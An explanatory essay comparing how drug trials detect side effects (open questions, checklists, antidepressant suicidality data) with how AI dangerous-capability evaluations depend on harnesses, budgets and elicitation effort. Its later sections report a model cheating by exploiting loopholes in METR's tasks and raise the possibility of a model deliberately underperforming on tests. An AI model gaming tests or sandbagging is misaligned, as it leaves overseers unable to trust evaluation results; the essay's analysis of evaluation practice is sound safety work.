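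The Belgian trial by Hermans and colleagues had the opposite result. Among 205 people with high blood pressure who were asked an open question, those taking amlodipine reported more side effects than those taking isradipine. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3.1 to 26.7, apparently in percentage points. The difference on the six-item checklist was not significant. Ankle swelling also differed significantly on the open question but not on the checklist, even though the checklist included it. Perhaps patients mentioned troublesome swelling without a reminder, while the checklist also picked up slight swelling from other causes.

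The largest of these trials, a German comparison of quinapril and metoprolol in 5,559 patients (Rosenthal and colleagues, 1996), is difficult to classify. Allen and colleagues write that only the questionnaire showed a significant difference between the drugs, but in their table only the doctor's open question did (P = 0.027, against 0.078 for the questionnaire). The table gives a difference of about 3 percentage points with the open question and 4 with the questionnaire. If the table is correct, the questionnaire showed a slightly larger difference but with more chance variation, so two of the four trials favour each method.

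Counting significant results this way is a poor test of the methods, since the two German differences were nearly the same size. A better test would check directly whether the difference between treatments changed with the question, but Allen and colleagues report no such test for these four trials. They draw no conclusion about which method distinguishes treatments better. They suggest that some trials may have been too small and that some of the drugs may have had similar side effects.

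An open question can be enough to reveal a drug's effect if the trial is large and the side effect is unusual. In a Norwegian trial of 828 people by Os and colleagues (1994), 8.5% of patients taking lisinopril volunteered that they had a cough, compared with 3.1% on nifedipine, a highly significant difference. Direct questions also showed that non-smokers had a cough more often than smokers (16% against 7%), which did not appear in the volunteered reports.

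### Whether a question can create a symptom

Critics of checklists worry most about suggestion. In the formula, a yes from someone who doesn't have the symptom lowers the checklist's specificity. A nocebo effect raises the true rate instead, because the patient really has the symptom. Patients may also blame the drug for a headache they would have had anyway.

Howick, Webster and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects*, combined 20 reviews that covered about 250,000 patients on placebo. Across the reviews, a median of 49% of placebo patients had an adverse event, and a median of 5% left the trial because of one. These figures don't show how much harm expectation causes, since many of the events would have happened without any treatment.

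Researchers can separate expectation from ordinary illness by comparing placebo with no treatment. Howick and colleagues found 15 trials that allowed this. Adverse events occurred in 6.5% of patients on placebo and 4.3% of untreated patients, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.07). All but one of these trials came from a review of acupuncture, in which the placebo is often a sham needle that may itself cause discomfort. In the remaining trial, 23 of 179 people on placebo and 18 of 174 untreated people had an adverse event. This comparison only weakly supports Howick and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary illness cannot explain all the adverse events on placebo.

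They cite better evidence that expectations matter from a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for unstable angina. The hospitals' review procedures differed, so only some patients received a written warning about side effects in the stomach and gut. About six times as many patients withdrew because of minor stomach complaints where the warning was included. Ulcers and bleeding, which doctors diagnosed, were about equally common with and without it.

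The hospitals were not chosen at random to give the warning, so other differences between them may have contributed. But those differences probably wouldn't affect minor complaints so strongly and leave ulcers and bleeding unchanged. The result shows that information about a side effect can change what patients report and whether they stay in a trial. It doesn't show that a checklist has the same effect, because patients received the warning before treatment and nobody varied the questions. A checklist repeated at every visit might work like a warning, especially for patients who have not heard of the side effect.

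Two analyses of placebo groups come closer to testing the question. Rief and colleagues found that the odds of a patient on placebo reporting an adverse event were 2.6 times as high with a structured assessment as with a spontaneous one (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.3). For example, if 20% of patients reported a symptom spontaneously, this ratio would correspond to about 39% with a structured assessment. Suggestion, better recall of everyday ailments, or both could explain the result.

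Amanzio and colleagues examined placebo groups in trials of migraine drugs and found no statistically significant difference between structured assessment and spontaneous reports for 21 of 24 types of event. Of the other three, nausea in trials of anti-inflammatory drugs was more common with structured assessment, while fatigue in the same trials and nausea in trials of triptans were more common with spontaneous reports. Since 24 tests should produce about one significant result by chance, these three differences are weak evidence that the method matters.

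Amanzio's result is also weak evidence that the question makes no difference. Most of the events affected only a small percentage of patients, so a comparison could easily miss a real difference. Trials also often describe their methods poorly, which led Häuser and colleagues to abandon a similar comparison they had planned in fibromyalgia trials. The saw palmetto study is more convincing than any of these analyses because it assigned the forms at random.

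That study has no gold standard, so it cannot settle the argument about suggestion either. Some designers add symptoms to their checklists that the drug is unlikely to cause. These offer a more direct test of suggestion, but only if the illness could not plausibly cause them either. Common complaints such as a runny nose would be unsuitable.

### How a placebo group removes false reports

Checklists can suggest side effects to patients, but if patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or placebo, a leading question should mislead both groups about equally. Researchers can then remove most of the false reports by subtracting the placebo rate. High placebo rates, such as the 14% of men and 20% of women on the vortioxetine label, are therefore not in themselves evidence that a questionnaire has failed.

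The experiment with British medical students is an example. Students given pentagastrin, a drug that makes the stomach produce acid, described an average of 2.1 unusual sensations when asked an open question and 3.2 when asked about particular symptoms. The specific questions added about one symptom per person both in this group and among the students given salt water, so the difference between the groups hardly changed. It was 2.1 with the open question and 2.2 with the specific ones. There were also few forgotten symptoms for the specific questions to recover, because the observer asked the open question repeatedly in the first nine minutes after the dose.

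Even with perfect blinding, false reports don't fully cancel out when the placebo rate is subtracted from the drug rate. In the invented example, the checklist produces false reports from 13.5% of patients on placebo but only 10.5% on the drug, because fewer patients on the drug are free of the symptom. The subtraction therefore removes 3 points too many. Howick and colleagues are right to warn that extra reports on placebo can make a drug look safer than it is. But missed symptoms can cause a much larger underestimate. The checklist underestimates the true difference of 20 points by 5, while the open question underestimates it by about 17.

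False reports also make the result less precise. If the checklist kept its sensitivity of 0.90 but produced no false reports, the trial would need about 70 patients in each group rather than 145. Researchers can reduce this loss of precision by requiring more evidence before they count a case, such as the second poor score that the vortioxetine label required.

The reply is much weaker if patients can guess their treatment. Dworkin and colleagues point out that characteristic side effects can reveal who is on the drug, even in a double-blind trial. Suppose a drug causes an obvious dry mouth but has no effect on headaches, which 10% of patients in both groups have. Those with a dry mouth may realise they are on the drug and look out for other problems. If this lowers the checklist's specificity from 0.85 to 0.75 in the drug group, the trial will record headaches in 31.5% of patients on the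 drug and 22.5% on placebo. The drug will appear to cause headaches in 9% of patients, and a larger trial will make this mistake look more certain.

Some researchers therefore use a placebo that imitates the drug's noticeable side effects. Trial staff can also ask patients at the end which treatment they think they received, and why. Guesses based on side effects are more worrying than correct guesses based on an improvement in the illness, which don't necessarily mean that the blinding failed. Asking about side effects with an open question doesn't solve this problem, since patients who think they are on the drug may also volunteer more complaints.

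Missed symptoms are most misleading in a non-inferiority trial. Dworkin and colleagues warn that flaws in the design or conduct of such a trial tend to favour the conclusion that the new treatment is no worse. In the invented example, the drug raises the symptom's true rate by 20 percentage points. With 145 patients in each group, asking the open question would typically produce a difference of 2.8 points, with the upper end of the confidence interval at only about 7. The drug would pass a test with a 10-point limit, as used in the vortioxetine analysis, even though its true effect was twice that limit.

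## Suicidal behaviour in antidepressant trials of young people

In most of the comparisons so far, direct questions found harms that open questions missed. The FDA found an exception when it pooled antidepressant trials in children and adolescents. Adverse-event reports, which staff had mostly gathered passively, showed about twice the rate of suicidal thoughts and behaviour on the drugs as on placebo. Answers to the suicide question on depression scales showed no increase.

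The FDA began its review after GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, reported a possible risk in June 2003. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes the agency's analysis of 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in 4,582 patients. The trials lasted 4 to 16 weeks, and no patient died by suicide.

### Reports and ratings from the same trials

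All but one of the trials came from drug companies, which had not set out to look for suicidal events. The FDA asked them to search their adverse-event databases for text such as "suic" and "overdos", and to send descriptions of every serious adverse event and accidental injury. This produced 427 possible cases. Columbia University assembled ten specialists, who classified the cases without knowing which patients had taken the drug and set aside 260 that had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm.

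*Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* (Posner, Oquendo and colleagues, 2007) describes the system the specialists used. According to the Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), Posner told a 2009 workshop that a third of the companies' own labels were wrong. Blind classification kept the specialists from favouring either group, but they could only classify events that patients or families had mentioned and staff had written down.

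In the final count, 61 of 2,414 patients on an antidepressant (2.53%) had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 26 of 2,073 on placebo (1.25%). When Hammad and colleagues compared patients within each trial and pooled the results, the risk was 1.95 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). In depression trials of SSRIs alone, it was 1.66 times as high (1.02 to 2.68). Only one trial, a government-funded study of fluoxetine, had a statistically significant result on its own.

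Seventeen of the trials also used a depression scale with an item on suicide. Patients counted as worse if their rating on that item rose one or two points above its starting level, depending on the scale, at any time during the trial. On this measure the ratio was about 0.9, with an interval from roughly 0.75 to 1.1.

The FDA acted on the adverse-event reports rather than the ratings, according to Psychiatric Times' *Relationship Between Antidepressant Initiation and Suicide Risk*. In 2004 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about suicide risk in children and adolescents. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

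The two results conflict less than the ratios suggest. Suicidal thoughts are common in depression, so a scale item can pick up many more patients than the reports do. If 15% of patients on placebo got worse on the item, and the drugs added the same 1.3 percentage points as in the reports, the ratio would be only 1.09, which is within the interval for the scales. The scales therefore give little reason to rule out an increase of that size.

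### Whether the drug changed what patients reported

The formula for wrong answers in the last section assumes that a question works equally well on drug and placebo, but passive reporting may not work equally well on both. A patient whose drug causes nausea or insomnia may call the clinic about it and also mention suicidal thoughts that a patient on placebo would not report. Patients who feel better may also talk more freely. Posner accepted at the workshop that side effects could have given patients on the drugs more chances to report a suicidal event, and *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* raises the same possibility.

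This bias would have to be large to explain the whole gap. If suicidal events were equally common in both groups, the trials must have recorded them twice as often in patients on the drugs, and so missed at least half of those in patients on placebo. That is easy to believe of passing suicidal thoughts, given how many sexual problems the Scandinavian patients left out, but harder to believe of suicide attempts.

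Thomas Laughren, who ran the FDA's psychiatry division and co-wrote the 2006 analysis, argued at the workshop that a reporting bias would not fit the pattern of results. The odds of a suicidal event on an antidepressant, relative to placebo, fell steadily with age:

| Age | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 2.2 |
| 18–24 | 1.55 |
| 25–30 | 1.00 |
| 31–64 | 0.77 |
| 65 and over | 0.39 |

Laughren asked why talkative patients and side effects should matter only in the young, since both exist at every age. But the ratios would still fall with age if side effects inflated the reports equally at all ages and the drugs protected older patients more than younger ones, so the trend doesn't rule out a bias. Laughren also noted that the association was stronger in psychiatric patients who were not depressed, which a reporting bias would not obviously produce.

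His best argument is that the association was stronger for suicidal behaviour than for suicidal thoughts. If patients on the drugs were merely more forthcoming, reports of suicidal thoughts should have increased most, because thoughts are much easier to conceal than attempts.

The 2006 analysis also found that patients on the drugs and on placebo stayed in treatment for about the same time in most of the trials, so the drug groups generally did not have longer to report events. The events were also spread over the weeks of treatment. If complaints about new side effects had prompted the reports, they might have clustered in the first weeks, when many side effects begin. But a direct effect of the drugs might also appear early, and there were too few events to study their timing closely.

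Evidence from outside the trials is consistent with the adverse-event reports. HealthDay's *Antidepressants Do Raise Kids' Suicide Risk* (2006) describes a study, led by Mark Olfson, of nearly 5,500 people. Those aged 6 to 18 who took antidepressants were 1.5 times as likely to attempt suicide as those who did not, while adults showed no such trend. A serious weakness is that the study did not assign treatment at random, and doctors often start an antidepressant because a young person has attempted suicide. Martin Plöderl, whom Aftab interviewed in *Antidepressants and the Tangle of Treatment-Related Suicidality*, nevertheless sees "quite some consensus" that the drugs can increase suicidal behaviour in children and adolescents.

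*Antidepressants in paediatric depression*, however, cites a placebo-controlled trial in which staff asked about suicidal events systematically and found no difference between duloxetine, fluoxetine and placebo. A single trial is a weak test of such a rare outcome. Even if staff identified every event, a trial would need about 1,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.25% to 2.5% in the share of patients with suicidal events.

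### Whether the scales missed the harm

The scales could also have missed a real increase. A clinician completes them at scheduled visits, so a crisis that begins and ends between visits may be missed. A patient who leaves the trial after an attempt may never be rated again. Hammad and colleagues reduced the problem by counting a rise at any point, even if the rating later fell, but they could still count only rises that were present when somebody asked. Researchers at a 2005 workshop, summarised in NIMH's *Assessing Suicidality During Antidepressant Treatment*, attributed some of the difficulty in measuring suicidal thoughts to their "transitory, private nature".

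The items also mix mild and dangerous states. Robert Gibbons and colleagues later reanalysed fluoxetine trials using the suicide item of a children's depression scale, and concluded that the drug did not increase risk. *Duty to Warn* (2020) objects that their threshold counted suicidal thoughts that usually occur when a child is angry, together with threats and attempts. If a drug made a few patients attempt suicide but eased the passing thoughts of many others, this count could stay the same or fall.

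Later trials show how much the choice of measure affects the total. In *Including People with Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors in CNS Clinical Trials*, a set of slides presenting his personal views, the FDA physician Zimri Yaseen compares several measures in the same patients. In trials of vortioxetine, the suicide item on one depression scale recorded suicidal thoughts in 57% of patients, both on the drug and on placebo. Adverse-event reports recorded them in 0.3% of each group. An item that counts more than half of all patients is poorly suited to finding a rare harm. Yaseen doesn't give the patients' ages, so the lack of a difference between drug and placebo is weak evidence about young people.

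### A trial that changed its method part-way

The TORDIA trial helps show what systematic questions add. It enrolled 334 adolescents whose depression had not improved on an SSRI. Nearly 60% had clinically significant suicidal thoughts at entry. Researchers randomly assigned them to another SSRI or to venlafaxine, with or without cognitive behaviour therapy. For the first half of the study, staff relied on spontaneous reports of self-harm. After the FDA raised its concerns in 2003–04, staff asked newly enrolled patients systematically about suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and self-injury.

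*Predictors of spontaneous and systematically assessed suicidal adverse events* (Brent and colleagues, 2009) compared the two periods over the first 12 weeks of treatment. The group sizes in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Spontaneous reports (181 patients) | Systematic questions (153 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any suicidal event | 8.8% | 20.9% |
| Suicide attempt | 3.9% | 6.5% |
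| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Serious event of either kind | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Median time to an event | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

Systematic questioning identified more than twice as many patients with a suicidal event, and eight times as many who had injured themselves without wanting to die. Most of the additional suicidal events fell short of an attempt, and the share of patients with an event of this kind rose from 5% to 14%. Systematic questioning also detected events three weeks earlier, which could give staff time to act.

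The rates of serious events, such as those that put the patient in hospital, did not differ significantly. PsychiatryOnline concluded that spontaneous reporting picked them up effectively. This makes sense, since parents and hospitals usually tell the trial staff about an admission even if the patient says nothing. The result also supports Laughren's argument, because the events hardest to overlook should be least affected by differences in how freely patients talk. But that argument should not be taken too far, because self-injury is also behaviour, and spontaneous reports missed most of it.

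Only 17 patients attempted suicide, seven in the first period and ten in the second, which is too few to show whether the method made a difference to suicide attempts. The ratio of the two rates is 1.7, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.3. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a third fewer attempts under systematic questioning to four times as many.

Researchers also did not randomly assign patients to the two methods. Patients who enrolled in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones, and by then the risk was in the news. Families and staff may have watched more closely and might have reported more problems spontaneously even without the new questions. The steady rate of serious events suggests that the later patients were not much sicker, but closer attention may also have prevented some serious events, which could hide a real difference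 between the groups. If researchers had randomly assigned patients to the two methods throughout the study, publicity and changes in care would have affected both groups alike.

TORDIA had no placebo group, so it can't show whether systematic questions would have removed the gap between antidepressants and placebo. Its results do hint that contact with staff matters. Self-injury without suicidal intent occurred earlier in patients who received therapy as well as a drug, and Brent and colleagues thought this was probably because staff saw and monitored them more. The difference in timing was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for patients' history of self-injury.

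### The FDA's guidance on asking about suicide

The older trials had not actively asked patients about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so the FDA advised companies to do so in future trials, rather than wait for patients to report them and classify the reports years later. It issued draft guidance in September 2010 and a revised draft, *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior*, in August 2012. The agency concedes that its earlier analyses found relatively few cases, that the descriptions were incomplete, and that patients' state before treatment was poorly recorded.

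The draft sets out 11 categories. Five cover suicidal thoughts, from a wish to be dead to a plan with some intent to carry it out. Another five cover suicidal behaviour, from preparations to death by suicide, and the last is self-injury without suicidal intent. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview, sorts answers directly into these categories. At the start, staff ask about suicidal thoughts and behaviour over the patient's whole life, and they repeat the questions at every planned visit. If the patient has nothing to report, the interview takes a minute or two.

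Asking everyone at the same visits should reduce the extra passive reporting that side effects cause in the drug group. Interviewers using the C-SSRS must also consider information from relatives, hospital records and other sources, not only what the patient admits. The FDA wants these assessments in nearly all trials of psychiatric drugs, epilepsy drugs and other neurological drugs that act on the brain. It also wants them in trials of drugs similar to certain others that have raised concern, including the acne drug isotretinoin and treatments for smoking and obesity.

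Individual trials will still have too few events to settle much. In the vortioxetine trials on Yaseen's slides, the C-SSRS recorded suicidal behaviour in 0.26% of patients on the drug and 0.14% on placebo, or about three people on the drug and one on placebo. The FDA therefore expects to pool many trials, and it warns that differences between questionnaires would make a signal harder to find. It also considers a trial's data less suitable for pooling if the trial adds the questions when already well under way, as a company might do after a safety scare.

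In July 2026, the FDA's guidance was still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are not legally binding. Researchers use it anyway. Penn IRB's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior Risk Mitigation Guidance* (2023), from a university ethics board, refers investigators to it and says the FDA recommends the C-SSRS. In the draft itself, the FDA calls the C-SSRS acceptable and also allows other instruments that use the same categories. In *Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors* (2024), another set of slides giving his personal views, Yaseen still judged the categories adequate for tracking suicidal events as a safety outcome.

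## The same AI model tested with more and less effort

AI companies and governments run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether new models can do things that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The result depends on how hard the testers try, much as the number of suicidal events recorded in the TORDIA trial depended on whether staff asked about them. A model that fails with one short instruction may succeed when it can run code, keep notes and work for several hours.

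Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these techniques for a model that its developer has already trained:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access
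- several answers to the same question, from which the testers choose the best
- an agent scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of deciding, acting and revising
- several copies of the model that criticise each other's work or debate it

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, mention two more things that many attackers would lack: further training on the dangerous task and a version of the model without safety training. The scaffold is part of the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it through the task.

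According to AISI, elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as increasing the computing power used to train it five to twenty times. That estimate comes from work in 2023, so it applies to much older models than those below. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods that work on one model or task often work poorly on another.

### Incident reports and targeted tests

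Ordinary use of a model resembles passive ascertainment, which counts only the side effects patients report without being asked. Most users never try to break into a company's network, and those who do have good reason to hide it. A developer can also train a model to refuse such requests, which may conceal the ability without removing it. A lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

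Reports of AI achievements have the same weakness as the schemes that collect suspected drug reactions, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on evidence from his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

A targeted test is closer to a checklist. Testers choose the tasks in advance, give every model the same ones and record the failures. A test with strong tools, a large budget and repeated attempts is more like the in-depth interviews in the African malaria trials, and like them it takes far more time and money.

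### Two harnesses for the same puzzles

The clearest comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the set-up. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that designs AI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

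ARC Prize's standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the game's history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

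| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is just as large when the level is the same, at 36 points for maximum effort and 45 for high effort. Reasoning effort made a big difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, where the scores had little room to rise. The higher-scoring adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs.

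OpenAI had already investigated the reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

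ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models. The adapter better reflects what customers can get from the model, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. A tester who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should care more about the higher score.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7%. That is about eight times Sol's score, rather than 13 times. Comparing scores from different harnesses is the same mistake as comparing one drug's checklist rate with another drug's volunteered rate.

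Readers of academic papers often can't tell how much effort researchers put into testing a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on models with a reasoning setting stated whether it was on. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests, so the audit doesn't show that better set-ups would have changed any paper's findings.

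ARC Prize also tested Astra while letting it write and run its own programs, and it regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The parallel with patients is loose here, because a checklist helps people report symptoms they already have, whereas a tool may supply part of the ability being tested. This difference matters more for ranking models than for judging the risk of cyberattacks, since attackers can use tools too.

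### More money for the same problems

Budgets have a similar effect to harnesses. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose ones he thought were important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each claim in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

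In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, using larger budgets and various harnesses, and it solved five problems across all attempts. Epoch AI puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

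A pricing error turned the official run into a small experiment of its own. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually continued to between $545 and $572. With that extra money, Astra solved a third problem for $405, and the researchers left it out of the score. The same run therefore gives two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. (The figure of $20,000 apparently counts each attempt only up to the intended limit. At the true prices, the run must have cost about $37,000.)

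Astra's results also varied between attempts. Of the five problems it solved, it solved two on every attempt, one on two of four attempts, and two on only one of three attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra made about three attempts at each of 56 of the other problems, 172 in total, and solved none of them, so it may be able to solve a few of those as well.

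Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a release of over 700 proofs. The solutions show how quickly a list of failures can go out of date, but not what Astra could have done with more money.

### Simulated cyberattacks

Budgets and harnesses also change the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows in one test. These are programming errors that let an attacker write data where a program doesn't expect it. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

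AISI's 2026 work covers newer models and longer attacks. *More compute, more capability* tested models with different budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million.

One of AISI's longer tests is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

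AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimates that the same increase in budget raises the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

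Small budgets have such a large effect because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, and that a task of about an hour requires millions. AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software tasks, and even there individual tasks varied a good deal. When a model runs out of tokens on a long task, testers can't tell whether it could have finished with more.

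A fixed budget can also distort the trend over time. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so AISI's estimate of progress over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That would shorten the horizon's doubling time by more than a third. In the Spanish studies of antidepressants, researchers could get steady rates of sexual dysfunction by keeping the questionnaire the same. A fixed token budget doesn't make the trend in AI progress similarly reliable, because models change in how well they use the budget.

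Counting completed steps and repeating attempts give a fuller picture of a model's ability than a single pass or fail. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the attack "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. At that rate, a single attempt would miss GPT-5.5's ability to finish the attack seven times out of ten. Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May is not evidence about the effect of testing effort, because the later version was in effect a different model under the same name.

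### When extra effort changed little

More elaborate testing does not always bring out more ability. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on unproved claims about sequences of whole numbers. The basic harness had three tools: a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining time and budget. On a sample of 100 claims, giving models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the results. Neither did replacing the basic harness with one that had a long-term memory and could delegate work to other copies of the model.

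The share of claims that a model resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear levelling off at $200 per claim. Adamczewski expects the best models to resolve about 216 of the 492 claims at $200 each, compared with 147 at $50, but the $50 figure comes from an older model. At ten points per tenfold increase, quadrupling the budget should add only about six percentage points, less than half of the 14-point gap between the two figures. The rest presumably reflects the newer model and chance variation in a sample of 100.

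METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, had a similar result with harnesses in February. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the companies' own coding products. Neither model's time horizon was much different from its time horizon in METR's default harnesses. METR thought this unsurprising, because people mostly use the products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks require the model to work alone.

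These results are compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness there discarded information the model needed, so restoring it helped a lot. Adding a library or longer instructions may help little if the model already has what it needs.

The benefit of extra computing also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, AISI found that every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model that gives health advice often can't check its work this way.

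### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, even if it failed many times before. Its test score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, at least for tasks of that kind. The count of side effects in a drug trial is not a lower bound in the same way, because a patient's report of a symptom doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

Failures are much harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out all of its abilities. Another tool, a better scaffold or more training might turn a failure into a success. A model might also underperform on purpose, and then more tools and money might not reveal its real ability.

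AISI's approach offers a partial answer. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers know they stopped too early. If it has levelled off, they have some evidence of a limit, but only for that harness. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's scores with the standard harness did not predict its scores with the adapter.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for deliberate misuse, evaluators would not need to find the absolute limit of a model's abilities if they could get more out of it than attackers can. They think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government with large resources and specialist staff. They consider this reasoning not enough for a model that acts harmfully on its own, since it might use abilities the evaluators never found.

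Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluation stands in for a real task, and the two may differ. A model that completes "The Last Ones" can break through that simulated network. This is good reason for concern about real networks, but it doesn't prove that the model could break into any particular company. A test can also underestimate what a model can do, because attackers may find approaches that the evaluators didn't try.

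### False successes and cheating

A lower bound is only reliable if the successes are genuine. If the scoring makes mistakes, extra attempts can produce false successes, just as extra symptoms on a checklist produce more false reports. If a proof checker wrongly accepted one failed attempt in a hundred, there would be an 82% chance of at least one false solution over 172 failed attempts. Astra's 172 failed attempts at the other Erdős problems produced none, which is some reassurance about the checker.

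Machine-checked proofs can still be wrong in another way, because somebody first has to translate the mathematical claim into Lean and may make a mistake. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's 147 successes with a second program. It did not confirm the solutions to five claims whose Lean versions had a defect, but it accepted two proofs that the first program could not finish checking. The total fell to 144, even though few other tests are scored so strictly.

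Cheating caused a far larger discrepancy for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model on its software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, so its figures are not comparable with AISI's 80% horizons.

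R&D World gives the results of three ways of scoring the same attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

The estimate varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the scoring rule. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed much of the information about long tasks.

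If a test is meant to show whether a model can do the work, cheating should not count as success. But counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes had not existed. So 11.3 hours is best read as a cautious estimate rather than an upper limit. In a test of hacking, the line between cheating and success is less clear, because finding an unintended way round a restriction is part of the skill.

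### A group without the model

METR's problem is about what counts as a success. Drug trials also need to know what would have happened without treatment. A test of a model working alone has no direct equivalent of a placebo group, but the question arises when people use a model to help them. Someone who completes a dangerous laboratory procedure with an AI model might also have managed it with a textbook and an internet search.

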